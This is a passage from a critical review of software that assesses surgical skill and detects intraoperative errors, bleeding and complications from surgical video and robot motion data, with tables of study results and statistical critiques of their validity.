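The table shows how several systems compared with human scores. Two come from Khalifa, Tahhan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated and Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Derived Performance Assessment in Surgical Simulation*, and two from a review of bowel surgery, *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer*. The bowel studies used scores from Japan's qualification system for keyhole surgeons, in which examiners grade videos of operations.

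| Task | Human standard | Agreement | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissecting pig tissue in a box trainer | GOALS | Correlation 0.86 to 0.91 | Khalifa and colleagues |
| Removing a brain tumour in virtual reality | Expert ratings | Intraclass correlation 0.84 | Khalifa and colleagues |
| Keyhole removal of the sigmoid colon, 60 test videos | Japanese examiners' scores | Rank correlation 0.81 | *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* |
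| Keyhole bowel surgery, 74 videos | Low, middle or high score group | 75% correct | *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* |
| Clipping the duct and artery in gallbladder removal | Rating from 1 to 5 | 70% within one point | Pedrett and colleagues |

The third result is the most impressive because it comes from real operations. Its score was a network's confidence that the view on screen matched a standard, well-exposed surgical field, and the network did not track instruments. However, with 60 test videos, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9, and the test videos came from the same collection as the training videos.

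The gallbladder result is weaker than it looks, because a program that gave every operation a 3 would be within one point of every rating except 1 and 5.

Good performance on single frames doesn't guarantee a good score either. One system in the bowel review measured how much of the operating time surgeons spent actively cutting tissue. It labelled 91% of frames correctly, but its F1 for the cutting frames was 0.58. Its measure of efficiency had a correlation of only 0.54 with the same measure worked out by hand, so the hand measurements accounted for less than a third of the variation in the automatic ones.

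### HeiChole, a shared test with a narrow range

HeiChole is the main public set of videos of real operations with skill ratings, and the general-purpose models tested by Zhang and colleagues failed on it. It contains 33 videos of keyhole gallbladder removal, totaling 22 hours. Heidelberg University Hospital and the nearby Salem Hospital supplied 15 each, and a hospital in Sinsheim supplied three. Wagner and colleagues published 24 videos for training and kept nine for testing, three from each hospital.

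Each HeiChole video has ratings for the whole operation and for two of its phases. The ratings cover four GOALS items and the difficulty of the case, for a total of 495. Two specially instructed medical students assigned the ratings and settled disagreements by discussion, so HeiChole measures agreement with trained students rather than with expert surgeons.

The students never gave a skill grade of 1 or 2, so a program that always outputs 4 for skill is never wrong by more than one point. In a public contest on the data in 2019, nine teams entered the phase-recognition task, but only one, from the surgical software company Caresyntax, attempted skill. Its network did almost the same as that program, giving every test video identical marks: 4 for depth perception, dexterity and efficiency, 3 for tissue handling and 2 for difficulty. The average error was 0.78 points. Caresyntax staff co-wrote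 the paper that reports this result.

The training method helps explain this outcome. The team trained its network to minimise the squared difference between its score and the human one. If a network detects nothing in the video that predicts the score, it minimises this difference by always giving the average training score, which rounds to the same whole number every time. With only 24 training operations, the network probably detected little that predicted the score.

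### DeepSkill

Yang Jian's group at Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou and Jia Fucang's group at the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology built a more recent system, DeepSkill, and described it in *JAMA Surgery* in August 2026. A news report by Zhu (朱, 2026), *研究人员推出智能手术技能评估系统* ("Researchers launch an intelligent system for assessing surgical skill"), explains how it works. The software tracks several instruments in ordinary keyhole video and calculates their speed, acceleration, smoothness, efficiency and coordination. A machine-learning model turns these measures into a skill grade and a continuous score. The software also produces maps of where the instruments moved, which a surgeon can review afterwards.

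Zhu reports that DeepSkill's scores agreed well with those of senior experts on real operations, and that the software separated skill levels better than residents and attending surgeons did. Its classifications also remained stable on data from other centres, including HeiChole. Zhu does not report the number of operations or raters, or a figure for agreement, so DeepSkill cannot be ranked against the systems in the table.

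The comparison with less senior doctors needs care. If DeepSkill was trained on senior experts' ratings, it may have outperformed residents partly by learning those experts' rating habits.

The HeiChole test is useful because German hospitals differ from Chinese ones in their equipment and probably in their technique. But students gave the original HeiChole ratings, which span only three grades. Unless senior surgeons rated the videos again, stable results on HeiChole are not evidence that the automated scores agree with experts. Jia also co-authored the HeiChole paper, as a member of a team that entered its phase-recognition contest.

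### Why telling novices from experts is weaker evidence

Many studies don't use expert ratings and instead test whether software can tell novices from experts. They often report very high accuracy. Among the 50 studies that Pedrett and colleagues reviewed, three reported 100% accuracy, all on the JIGSAWS dataset. More recently, STITCHES's *Robot motion data predicts surgeon experience* (2026) reported a score of 0.97 out of 1 for separating attending surgeons from trainees in gallbladder dissection.

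JIGSAWS contains recordings of eight surgeons suturing, tying knots and passing needles on a robotic training model, repeating each task five times. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (2026) counts 20 expert videos of suturing, with two camera views of each attempt, which amounts to ten attempts by just two experts. If a study puts some of a surgeon's attempts in the training set and others in the test set, the software can succeed by recognising that surgeon's style. If the study keeps all of one expert's attempts out of the training set, the software has only one other expert to learn from.

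Even in a large sample of surgeons, beginners and experts differ so much that a crude measure can tell them apart, perhaps even the time taken to tie a knot. Training programmes usually need to compare people at a similar stage, where the differences are smaller and the software's errors matter more.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose software reproduces experts' OSATS totals with a random error whose standard deviation is 3 points. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

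σ / √(σ² + 3²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the experts' scores. In a mixed group of students and senior surgeons, σ might be 6, which gives a correlation of 0.89. Among trainees in the same year it might be 2, and the correlation falls to 0.55. The software and its errors are exactly the same in both cases.

The bowel study with three score groups fits this pattern. The model identified low-scoring surgeons with a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.5%, but put only 75% of all cases in the right group. If these figures come from the same classifications, most of its mistakes must have been confusing the middle and high groups.

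Experience is also an imperfect measure of skill. Pedrett and colleagues point out that labels based on years in training or number of operations do not reflect how well a surgeon operates. *Decoding surgical skill*, a study of gallbladder removal, found no correlation between surgeons' backgrounds and their rated skill. Software trained to recognise experience may therefore give a skilled trainee a low score and an unskilled senior surgeon a high one.

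Some studies label surgeons "novice" or "expert" by their rated scores rather than their experience. The 2026 paper that counts the JIGSAWS videos also uses cataract operations, which human raters had scored on a continuous scale up to 5. It labels everyone below 3.8 a novice and everyone else an expert. A surgeon who scored 3.9 is therefore grouped with one who scored 5 but not with one who scored 3.7. *SurgSkill-Bench* makes a similar split at the median for one of its analyses, but warns that the cut-offs are not clinically validated standards of competence. In its main test, software has to predict the raters' average score on each item, which preserves the differences between surgeons of similar skill.

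### What counts as evidence for a score

Agreement with experts is only part of the case for a skill score. Medical educators often use a framework by the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validity depends on how people interpret and use a score. The same score could be good enough for practice feedback but not for a licensing decision. Mainwaring and colleagues assessed 13 studies of AI tools for gallbladder removal against six kinds of evidence from this framework.

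| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | What the review found for AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the score cover the skills that matter? | Generally moderate to strong |
| Response process | Did raters and software produce scores as intended, with trained raters and clear rules? | Often little detail on how skill raters were trained or how far they agreed |
| Internal structure | Are the scores consistent across items, raters and repeat measurements? | Reported in 5 of 13 studies |
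| Generalisability | Do the scores hold for other surgeons, patients and hospitals? | Limited in 8 of 13 studies |
| Relations to other variables | Do the scores match experience, other scales or results they ought to match? | Limited to moderate |
| Consequences | Does using the score do good or harm? | No evidence |

Even 5 in 13 is a generous count, because most of the evidence the reviewers classed as internal structure was accuracy, area under the curve and cross-validation results. These measure how well a model reproduced its labels, not whether it would give the same surgeon a similar score on two comparable operations. Few studies formally tested whether results were reproducible.

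Of the 13 studies, six concern the critical view of safety, three recognise phases and four classify skill directly. The strongest content evidence comes from the critical view studies, because surgeons already agree on what that view should look like but have no equally precise definition of good tissue handling.

Mainwaring and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2025, so their review does not cover DeepSkill. They concluded that no tool, human or automated, had enough evidence to serve as a gold standard. Established scales such as GOALS and OSATS can act as practical reference standards, but software trained on them may reproduce their faults.

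### Simulators, real operations and risk of bias

Reviews over the past three years have found few tests on real patients. In 2023, Pedrett and colleagues found that 11 of 50 studies used real operations. Gorini, de la Plaza Llamas and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, searched up to June 2025 and found that about five of 37 studies of skill assessment and training assessed real operations. The two reviews covered different specialties, so the lower share in the second doesn't show a decline, but it gives no sign of a shift towards real surgery.

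Scores are easier to compare on a simulator because every surgeon attempts the same task under the same conditions. But a simulator also removes much of what makes surgery hard to score, such as bleeding, unusual anatomy and help from colleagues. In Pedrett and colleagues' review, the five studies of real operations that gave an accuracy figure reported best results between 75% and 92%, while many of the simulator studies that used the JIGSAWS dataset reported 95% or more. The tasks and categories differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much performance might fall in an operating room.

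Khalifa and colleagues set out to review only simulation studies and found 29, which reported validity and reliability inconsistently. Their selection is looser than their rules suggest, as it includes at least two studies of video from real bowel operations and one that they label as not involving AI. Their results are therefore more useful as a catalogue of individual studies than as an average for the field.

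External validation remains rare. Pedrett and colleagues found it in four of 50 studies. One of the four evaluated SAIS, a system for robotic surgery, which its developers trained at one hospital and tested at two others. Gorini and colleagues found external or multicentre validation in three of 37 studies.

The reviewers also checked for flaws in study design that could make the software seem better than it is. In the 2023 review, only eight of the 50 studies had a low overall risk of such bias. Mainwaring and colleagues gave that rating to three of their 13. The most common weakness in the 13 was the choice of patients, which put four studies at high risk of bias, while another six did not report enough to judge. Most of the operations were planned and uncomplicated, with few badly inflamed gallbladders. Scores from such cases are therefore weak evidence of how the software would rate a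 surgeon who takes on difficult ones.

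## Does a higher skill score mean better results for patients?

Software that matches expert ratings of skill is useful only if those ratings reflect what happens to patients. In one type of weight-loss operation, patients of the lowest-rated surgeons had almost three times as many complications as patients of the highest-rated surgeons, but this link was not found in a second type. There is less evidence for software. Video and motion data can predict some results moderately well, but the studies are small and don't clearly separate a surgeon's skill from the difficulty of the case.

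### One video each from 20 surgeons

In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues studied 20 surgeons in Michigan who volunteered to have their skill rated. Each sent in one video of a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the bowel. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video. The researchers compared the ratings with the results of more than 10,000 patients.

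| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Patients who died | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Patients who had another operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Operating time | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The differences are large, but each column covers only five surgeons, so one unusual surgeon could shift its figures noticeably. According to a 2014 letter under the same title, the finding also might not hold for other types of surgery, since gastric bypass follows a fairly standard technique.

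Later work supports that warning. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* examined 20 surgeons whose skill had been rated on gastric bypass and compared their results in sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach and leaves the bowel alone. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons, 6.4% for the middle group and 5.5% for the bottom group. The top group was still faster, taking 76 minutes compared with 88 for the bottom group.

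The earlier lack of effect may have arisen because the ratings came from a different operation, so *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* used ratings of sleeve videos. It again found no significant effect on overall complications, although patients of top-rated surgeons had fewer obstructions, bleeds and repeat operations. Of these surgeons, 83% reinforced the staple line and 83% checked the result with a camera inside the stomach, while none in the comparison group did either. Some of the benefit may come from these choices rather than from better technical skill.

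All these ratings came from people. Software that reproduced them perfectly would inherit the same mixed record.

### Forecasting recovery after prostate surgery

Another approach is to look for patterns in the video that go with good results, without rating skill. In a July 2026 press release, *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery*, the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai announced software that can forecast recovery as well as human experts' annotations can. Li, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying study in *End to end AI system for surgical gesture sequence recognition*. Most of them work at Cedars-Sinai, which owns the system according to a notice in their 2025 preprint.

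The software predicts whether a man will have recovered erectile function 12 months after robotic removal of the prostate. The nerves that control erections run along the prostate, and the surgeon tries to separate them from it without damage. The software analyses this step in four stages:

1. A neural network labels each frame with one of ten gestures, such as peeling tissue, spreading it or cutting it with heat.
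2. A second program finds the points where the gesture changes and turns the frames into a sequence. A typical ten-minute video contains about 260 gestures of two seconds each.
3. From this sequence the software calculates 2,484 measures, including how often each gesture occurs, how long it lasts and what tends to follow it.
4. Another model uses these measures to predict recovery, yes or no.

Li and colleagues used 294 videos from 23 surgeons at four hospitals, and tested the software's forecasts of recovery on 138 patients. The software was right for 79% of them (95% confidence interval 67% to 91%). When people labelled the gestures by hand, the same kind of model was right for 75% (64% to 86%). The human experts only labelled gestures, and no surgeons were asked to forecast recovery, so the result means that software can take over the labelling, which is slow and expensive.

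The 79% accuracy is hard to judge because the article does not give the share of men who recovered. If 70% of the men had the same outcome, a model that always predicted that outcome would be 70% accurate, which is within both confidence intervals.

The test was also probably easier than one at a new hospital would be. Each video shows one side of the prostate, and the 138 patients all had video of both sides, so about 276 of the 294 videos are theirs. Li and colleagues held back only about a tenth of the videos for testing in each round of training, so for many patients the gesture network had probably trained on human labels of the same video it later labeled.

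Men who recovered had operations with more peeling and spreading and less use of heat. Of the 50 measures most strongly linked to recovery, 25 were the same whether software or people had labelled the gestures. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one, so the software clearly picks up much of what the human labellers do. The overlap is weaker evidence that the gestures affect recovery. About 124 of the 2,484 measures would pass the usual significance test by chance, and a chance pattern in these 138 men would show up with both sets of labels.

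Earlier studies had similar findings, though they are not independent. *Surgical performance metrics for 1-year patient-reported outcomes after radical prostatectomy* (Heard, Ghaffar and colleagues, 2025) used hand-labelled gestures from 157 patients and 28 surgeons. Each 0.1 increase in its measure of peeling and pushing was associated with 66% higher odds of recovery. Andrew Hung of Cedars-Sinai is the last-named author of both papers, and some patients may be in both. *AI model predicts patient outcomes from surgical gestures* (2026) added information about the anatomy and each gesture's purpose for 147 patients. The model's score rose from 0.78 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.92) to 0.85 (0.66 to 0.96), but the intervals largely overlap.

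None of these gesture measures is a skill score, and the difference may matter. *Computer vision for evaluating retraction of the neurovascular bundle during nerve-sparing prostatectomy* compared 32 men who had recovered at 12 months with 32 who had not. Ratings of the surgeon's tissue handling and retraction were about the same in both groups, though a sample of 64 could miss a modest difference. Li and colleagues also found that a longer nerve-sparing step was associated with better recovery. Surgeons get higher scores for efficiency on the usual rating scales, so a surgeon who takes care could score lower.

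### What a robot's motion data reveals

The 0.97 that robot motion data scored for separating attending surgeons from trainees comes from a 2026 study in *Annals of Surgery* by Ballo, Filicori and colleagues. They analysed 234 recorded gallbladder dissections and also tried to predict outcomes, with much less success. STITCHES, a newsletter for surgeons, gives these scores:

| Information used | Score for predicting outcomes |
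|---|---|
| Motion data | 0.72 |
| Clinical details | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.75 |

If these scores are areas under the ROC curve, as is usual, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. On that scale, motion data is nearly perfect at identifying experienced surgeons, but less than halfway from guessing to perfect at predicting outcomes. Experience affects nearly every movement a surgeon makes, while an outcome also depends on the patient, the disease and everything that happens after the dissection.

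Motion data and clinical details each scored 0.72, and combining them raised the score to 0.75. If they carried separate information, the combined score should have been about 0.80, so they probably overlap. One likely reason is that both reflect how diseased the gallbladder was. STITCHES does not name the outcomes, so we can't tell how much a score of 0.72 would matter to a patient.

In a Japanese study, *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, Ueki, Hara and colleagues (2026) recorded the hand movements of 16 surgeons as they joined the bladder to the urethra in 98 prostate removals. Their model separated certified instructors from other surgeons with an area under the curve of 0.89. This fell to 0.57 for surgeons the model had not seen, so it had partly learned to recognise individuals. A simpler model with three measures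 did better, at 0.79 to 0.84.

The instructors' patients did not clearly do better, despite the paper's title. Average blood loss was 151 mL for instructors and 203 mL for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The join leaked in 4 of the instructors' 68 patients and 1 of the others' 30. Three months after surgery, 46% of the instructors' patients no longer needed incontinence pads, compared with 23% of the others'. By six months, the figures were 59% and 53%. An early benefit is plausible, but the study was too small to establish it.

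### Other reasons for a good or bad result

Differences in case difficulty can link low scores to complications even when surgeons don't differ in skill. Suppose all surgeons are equally good. In easy cases, they score 4 out of 5 on average and 1% of patients have complications. In hard cases, with inflamed tissue that bleeds and sticks, the same surgeons average 3 and 6% of patients have complications. Low scores would then predict complications, even though switching surgeons would not change a patient's risk.

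The prostate findings could be read this way. A surgeon who uses a lot of heat may be damaging nerves, or may be stopping bleeding that would have made the operation go badly anyway. Li and colleagues suggest that bleeding is the likely reason peeling followed by heat was associated with worse recovery. They also propose alerting surgeons who depart from favourable patterns. Alerts would help only if the gestures themselves cause the harm, and no form of live assistance has yet been shown to benefit patients.

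The prostate and robot-motion studies matched each recording with the outcome of the same operation, so the difficulty of the case could affect both the skill measure and the outcome. Birkmeyer and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing one video from each surgeon with the results of that surgeon's patients in general, because the difficulty of the filmed case could not cause complications in other patients.

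Researchers can try to adjust for difficulty, but recordings alone may not measure it well. In *Decoding surgical proficiency and complexity*, Shin, Fanta and colleagues (2025) predicted the complexity of 561 robotic hernia repairs. Their predictions had an F1 score of 0.87 using motion data and clinical details, but 0.58 using motion data alone. The team included staff from Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots.

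Case difficulty can also hide a real effect of skill. Hospitals often give the hardest cases to their best surgeons, whose results then look ordinary. Trainees get easier cases, and a senior colleague can step in. In *Robotic cholecystectomy during surgical training*, surgeons and trainees with no previous robotic experience removed 441 gallbladders under senior supervision. No patient was injured during surgery, and six had complications afterwards.

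The patient's health matters too. In the study of 64 men, those who recovered erectile function had an average age of 60.7, compared with 65.7 for those who didn't. Li and colleagues left patient factors out of their model because their earlier work had found that these added almost nothing. However, *Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance* (2022) suggests that such factors are useful. Two teams built separate models from 80 operations, and the models using clinical features alone scored 0.69 and 0.65, not far below the 0.77 and 0.68 for gestures.

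The team and the aftercare also affect results, but they are harder to measure. A ward that notices a leak early can prevent a second operation, no matter who did the first. Birkmeyer's design does not remove this influence, because a surgeon's patients mostly share the same hospital and staff. In the sleeve study, the top-rated surgeons did 240 weight-loss operations a year, compared with 105 for the bottom group, so the top surgeons' teams also had far more practice.

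### Too few complications to check one surgeon

Even with perfect adjustment for all of this, a hospital could rarely check a single surgeon's score against that surgeon's results. The six complications in 441 robotic gallbladder removals give a rate of 1.4%. Two hypothetical surgeons might each do 100 operations a year, surgeon A with this complication rate and surgeon B with twice that, 2.8%.

On average, surgeon A will have 1.4 complications a year and surgeon B will have 2.8. But chance has a large effect on such small numbers. A will have a year with none about 24% of the time, and B about 6% of the time. In about one year out of three, B will have no more complications than A, and a skill score that correctly ranked A higher would seem wrong or useless. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the hospital would need about 1,600 operations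 from each surgeon, which would take 16 years.

The injuries surgeons most want to prevent are rarer still. STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) reports 20 bile duct injuries in 32,740 gallbladder removals, or about one in 1,600. Most surgeons would go many years without one, whatever their score. Birkmeyer and colleagues could find a link between skill scores and complications because complications of gastric bypass were common and they had about 500 patients per surgeon. But they compared groups of surgeons, and a difference between groups does not show that the score is reliable for each surgeon.

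Rare complications can also make a prediction model look better than it is. *Investigating surgeon performance metrics as key predictors of robotic herniorrhaphy outcomes* reports that motion data predicted complications with an accuracy of 0.95, precision of 0.92, recall of 0.95 and F1 of 0.92. Recall and accuracy are always equal when researchers average recall over patients with and without complications, weighted by the size of each group. If the study did this and 5% of its patients had complications, a program that always predicted "no complication" would have an accuracy of 0.95, precision of 0.90, recall of 0.95 and F1 of 0.93.

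## Can software recognise a surgical error or injury when it happens?

Serious complications are too rare to use for judging an individual surgeon. Small errors happen in most operations, so software that recognised them would provide far more evidence. So far, software can recognise them in only a few tasks, and it makes many mistakes. One of the newest bleeding detectors, built for weight-loss surgery, flags about four in five of the video clips that contain bleeding. But almost half of its flags are false alarms, and each flag covers five minutes of video.

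### Errors, near misses and adverse events

The most detailed method for labelling errors is OCHRA, short for Objective (or Observational) Clinical Human Reliability Analysis. It is based on methods that the nuclear and aviation industries use to predict where people are likely to make mistakes. Researchers in Dundee adapted these to recordings of operations, as Tang and Cuschieri (2020) explain in *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis*. A rater divides the operation into steps and tasks, watches the unedited video and notes what went wrong, how it happened and what followed.

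OCHRA classifies errors by type and by consequence. In a procedural error, the surgeon leaves out a step or does it in the wrong order. In an execution error, the surgeon does the right step badly, for example with too much force. Either type is "consequential" if it causes harm or needs correcting. It is "inconsequential" if it causes no harm and needs no correction, but could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances. Tang and Cuschieri treat inconsequential errors as near misses.

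Software needs separate labels for errors, near misses and adverse events because they look different on screen. Rough handling can be a near miss that tears nothing, and bleeding can start despite correct technique, so a network trained to find only one of them will overlook cases of the other.

The choice of label also changes how common the problem seems. Mascagni and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of operations have an adverse event, and note that conventional records miss many. In *Analyzing the impact of surgical technique on intraoperative adverse events*, Lavanchy, Alapatt and colleagues (2025) analysed 797 events from video of 140 keyhole gastric bypasses, or nearly six per operation.

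### How far human raters agree

In *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*, Boal, Reali and colleagues (2025) applied OCHRA to 110 hours of video from 30 operations. The raters found 538 errors, not counting 1,002 instances of instruments clashing or needles going out of view. Of the 538 errors, 279 were near misses, 256 had minor consequences and 3 had major ones.

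Two trained raters labelled 11 of the videos independently. Of all the errors that either rater marked, the median share on which both agreed was 35%. This rose to 90% after the raters compared notes and agreed on thresholds. Both figures are for the same 11 videos, so the 90% shows that the raters could settle their differences, not how well they would agree on a new operation.

Most disagreements arose because one rater had missed an error, which is understandable given that a typical video took 5 hours 45 minutes to label. Missed errors also distort tests of software, because a program that correctly flags one has it scored as a false alarm. Other disagreements were about what counted as an error. For example, a surgeon may pull tissue to the right tension and still cause a little bleeding, which one rater records as an error and another doesn't.

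Boal and colleagues found that major errors were associated with complications after surgery. There were only three such errors, so a different outcome in one patient could have changed that finding.

### Detecting errors in suturing

Some of the same researchers ran an early test on real robotic operations. *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing* (Sirajudeen, Boal and colleagues, 2024) used 54 videos of surgeons stitching a group of veins during prostate removal. Rating skill and errors in these 266 minutes of video took about 100 hours. The raters marked 2,507 errors, an average of 46 per video, most of them small. Poor instrument control accounted for 686 and repeated attempts for 510, and only 113 involved tissue damage.

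The researchers then trained five networks to decide whether each frame showed an error. The best had an area under the ROC curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two strongest networks detected long errors better than short ones, which they tended to miss.

Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026) tried to improve on this by giving the software more to go on. Their detector, described in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, combines video with written descriptions and, where available, kinematics. It works in four stages:

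1. The software takes a two-second window of ten frames, and an image network turns each frame into features. If the robot's data are available, it adds 14 numbers per frame, which give the position, velocity and jaw angle of two instruments.
2. A language network turns a set of written descriptions into features of the same kind. A description might be that the surgeon is pushing the needle through tissue but at the wrong angle.
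3. The software compares every description with every frame.
4. It combines the result with a summary of how the scene changed during the window, and outputs the probability that the window contains an error.

The comparison in the third stage uses the attention formula

H = softmax(G × Lᵀ / √d) × L

where G holds the features of the descriptions, L those of the frames, and d is the number of features. Each description receives a weighted average of the frames, with the most weight on the frames that resemble it. The descriptions therefore tell the network what to look for, and nobody has to label every gesture in the video.

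Roodabeh and colleagues tested the detector on bench exercises and on operations. For the bench exercises, they used 67 attempts at suturing and needle passing from JIGSAWS, the set recorded on a robotic training model. For the operations, they used 48 suturing videos from the collection that Sirajudeen and colleagues had used, 40 for training and 8 for testing. The table gives the results for the best version of the new detector on each set.

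| Method | Information used | F1, bench | F1, operations | Accuracy, operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network alone | Video | 0.719 | 0.590 | 47.0% |
| SEDMamba | Video | 0.683 | 0.640 | 61.0% |
| Chain-of-Gesture, simplified | Video and gesture descriptions | 0.724 | 0.580 | 68.0% |
| New detector | Video and descriptions | 0.745 | 0.746 | 62.3% |
| New detector | Video, descriptions and kinematics | 0.760 | Not tested | Not tested |

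The gains in bench tests are small. Adding kinematic data raised F1 by 0.015, while scores varied between rounds of testing with a standard deviation of more than 0.04. The full version of Chain-of-Gesture, an earlier detector, scored within about 1.5% of the new one, though it can't run on live video. The training data in these rounds also included all eight surgeons, which can inflate the scores.

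The result on real operations looks much better, but the numbers don't fit together. The paper puts the share of windows with an error at about 40%. The share of windows that the software correctly flagged follows from the two scores:

F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)) = 0.746 × 0.377 / (2 × 0.254) = 0.55

At least 55% of the windows must therefore have contained an error, although the scores of the three other methods are compatible with a share of 40%. If the true share was 55% or more, a program that flagged every window would have an F1 of at least 0.71, and most of the apparent gain would disappear.

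The detector takes about 36 milliseconds per window, so it could keep up with an operation. But Roodabeh and colleagues say they have yet to show that it works beyond suturing and needle passing, in procedures that follow a less fixed pattern.

### Fresh bleeding and leftover blood

Surgical video can show blood when nothing has gone wrong, because surgeons expect some bleeding when they cut, and blood from a vessel they have already sealed can stay in view for a long time. Mishra, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *DBT-Bleed* to separate these cases from unintended bleeding. They used the 140 gastric bypasses from Strasbourg and Bern that Lavanchy and colleagues had reviewed. They describe their target as bleeding caused by a manual error, but the labels mark adverse events, so they don't establish that the surgeon made an error.

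The software works on clips of 300 frames, taken one per second. It first picks out the frames with the most varied shades of red. For each frame it calculates the entropy

S = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k)

where p(k) is the share of pixels with red level k, from 0 to 255. A still pool of old blood tends to have a narrow range of reds and a low S, while active bleeding tends to produce a wider range. The software divides the clip into segments and keeps the highest-scoring frame from each, so the selection still covers the whole five minutes.

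Two parallel branches, one for bleeding and one for normal scenes, then follow how the selected frames change over time. The software compares the results with short phrases such as "active bleeding" and gives one probability for the clip. Choosing the frames raised F1 by 4.8 points, compared with 1.9 for the added analysis of change over time.

The test set had 1,151 clips, 267 of them with bleeding. DBT-Bleed flagged 79% of those 267 and had an F1 score of 0.65, which together imply about 210 correct flags and 170 false alarms. The next best method had an F1 score of 0.58. Neighbouring clips overlap, so one bleed can count twice. DBT-Bleed chooses its frames from the whole clip, so a surgeon would normally have seen the blood long before the software gave its answer.

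Mishra and colleagues also ran the finished model on 192 clips of pituitary surgery performed through the nose. F1 rose to 0.83, which they attributed to sharper images and stronger colours. A simpler explanation is that two-thirds of these clips contain bleeding, so a program that flagged every clip would score 0.80. All four rival methods scored below that. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for such a program, fell from 0.53 on gastric bypass to 0.35. The model does recognise some bleeding in an unfamiliar operation, but less well than one would conclude from the F1 alone.

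Other bleeding detectors are hard to compare. *AI-based automated bleeding monitoring in conventional and robot-assisted laparoscopic surgery* (Magara, Sivarasu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found accuracies from 78% to 100% and F1 scores from 0.34 to 0.90. The reviewers could not pool these results because some studies counted frames and others counted pixels or whole events. The system with the lowest F1 score had an accuracy of 85%, although it found only 31% of the bleeding and 60% of its flags were wrong. The study that reported 100% accuracy used five bowel operations.

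Magara and colleagues consider a Japanese detector for bowel surgery one of the most generalisable. Its developers used 27 operations from several hospitals, and five surgeons reviewed the labels on more than 34,000 images. The detector processes 30 frames a second, fast enough for live use, and had an average precision of 57%. Another system, BLAIR, displays bleeding alerts on the surgeon's console during robotic prostate removal, but all its developers' videos came from one hospital. Few of the 21 studies included external validation, and none measured results for patients, such as the number of blood transfusions.

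### Rare complications in cataract surgery

In a cataract operation, the surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. Sachdeva, Kumari and colleagues (2025) built *CataractCompDetect* to find three complications in recordings of this operation. They collected 53 videos at an eye hospital in Bengaluru, 21 of them with at least one complication.

The software relies on experts to mark the stages of the operation, because each complication tends to occur at particular points, and on someone to click on the iris and pupil so that it can track them. It then looks for one warning sign per complication: iris-coloured tissue outside the iris, a long straight edge inside the pupil, or a bulge in the pupil's outline. It sends images from up to five suspicious stretches of video to GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini, general-purpose models from OpenAI, which classify the complication as present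 or absent. Some of the researchers work at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

| Complication | Operations with it | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris prolapse (the iris slips out through the cut) | 11 of 53 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Posterior capsule rupture (the membrane behind the lens tears) | 12 of 51 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Vitreous loss (gel from the back of the eye moves forward) | 12 of 51 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

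With only 12 ruptures, the true share the software can find could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The 12 vitreous losses occurred in the same 12 patients as the ruptures, so the last two rows aren't independent evidence.

The test probably also overstates the system's accuracy. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini to detect vitreous loss because it found 9 of the 12 cases and GPT-5 found only 3, but they made this choice using the same videos that they report as the test. For ruptures, the language model did not change the final result. The search for straight edges had already narrowed the 51 videos to 11, and the model accepted all 11, including four false alarms.

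Sachdeva and colleagues had no earlier method to compare theirs with, but operation length would have been an interesting baseline. Operations with a rupture lasted 50 minutes on average, and those without any complication lasted 18. Length alone might have identified many of the ruptures, although only after the operation was over.

### Why these events are hard to learn

Networks learn from examples, and serious errors are rare. Boal and colleagues found three major errors in 30 operations and spent an average of six hours labelling each operation. At that rate, collecting 1,000 major errors would take 10,000 operations and 60,000 hours of labelling, more than 30 years of full-time work for one person. Researchers can reduce this work by seeking out operations with complications, as the cataract team did. But the software is then trained and tested on videos with a far higher share of complications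 than a hospital sees, which makes its alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice.

Many of the events are also short. A needle can slip in less than a second, and a system that analyses long stretches of video to gain context may average the slip away. Shorter windows give the software less context for judging whether a movement was a mistake. Mascagni and colleagues add that it is often unclear where the lead-up to an adverse event ends and the event begins, so even the correct label for a frame can be a matter of opinion.

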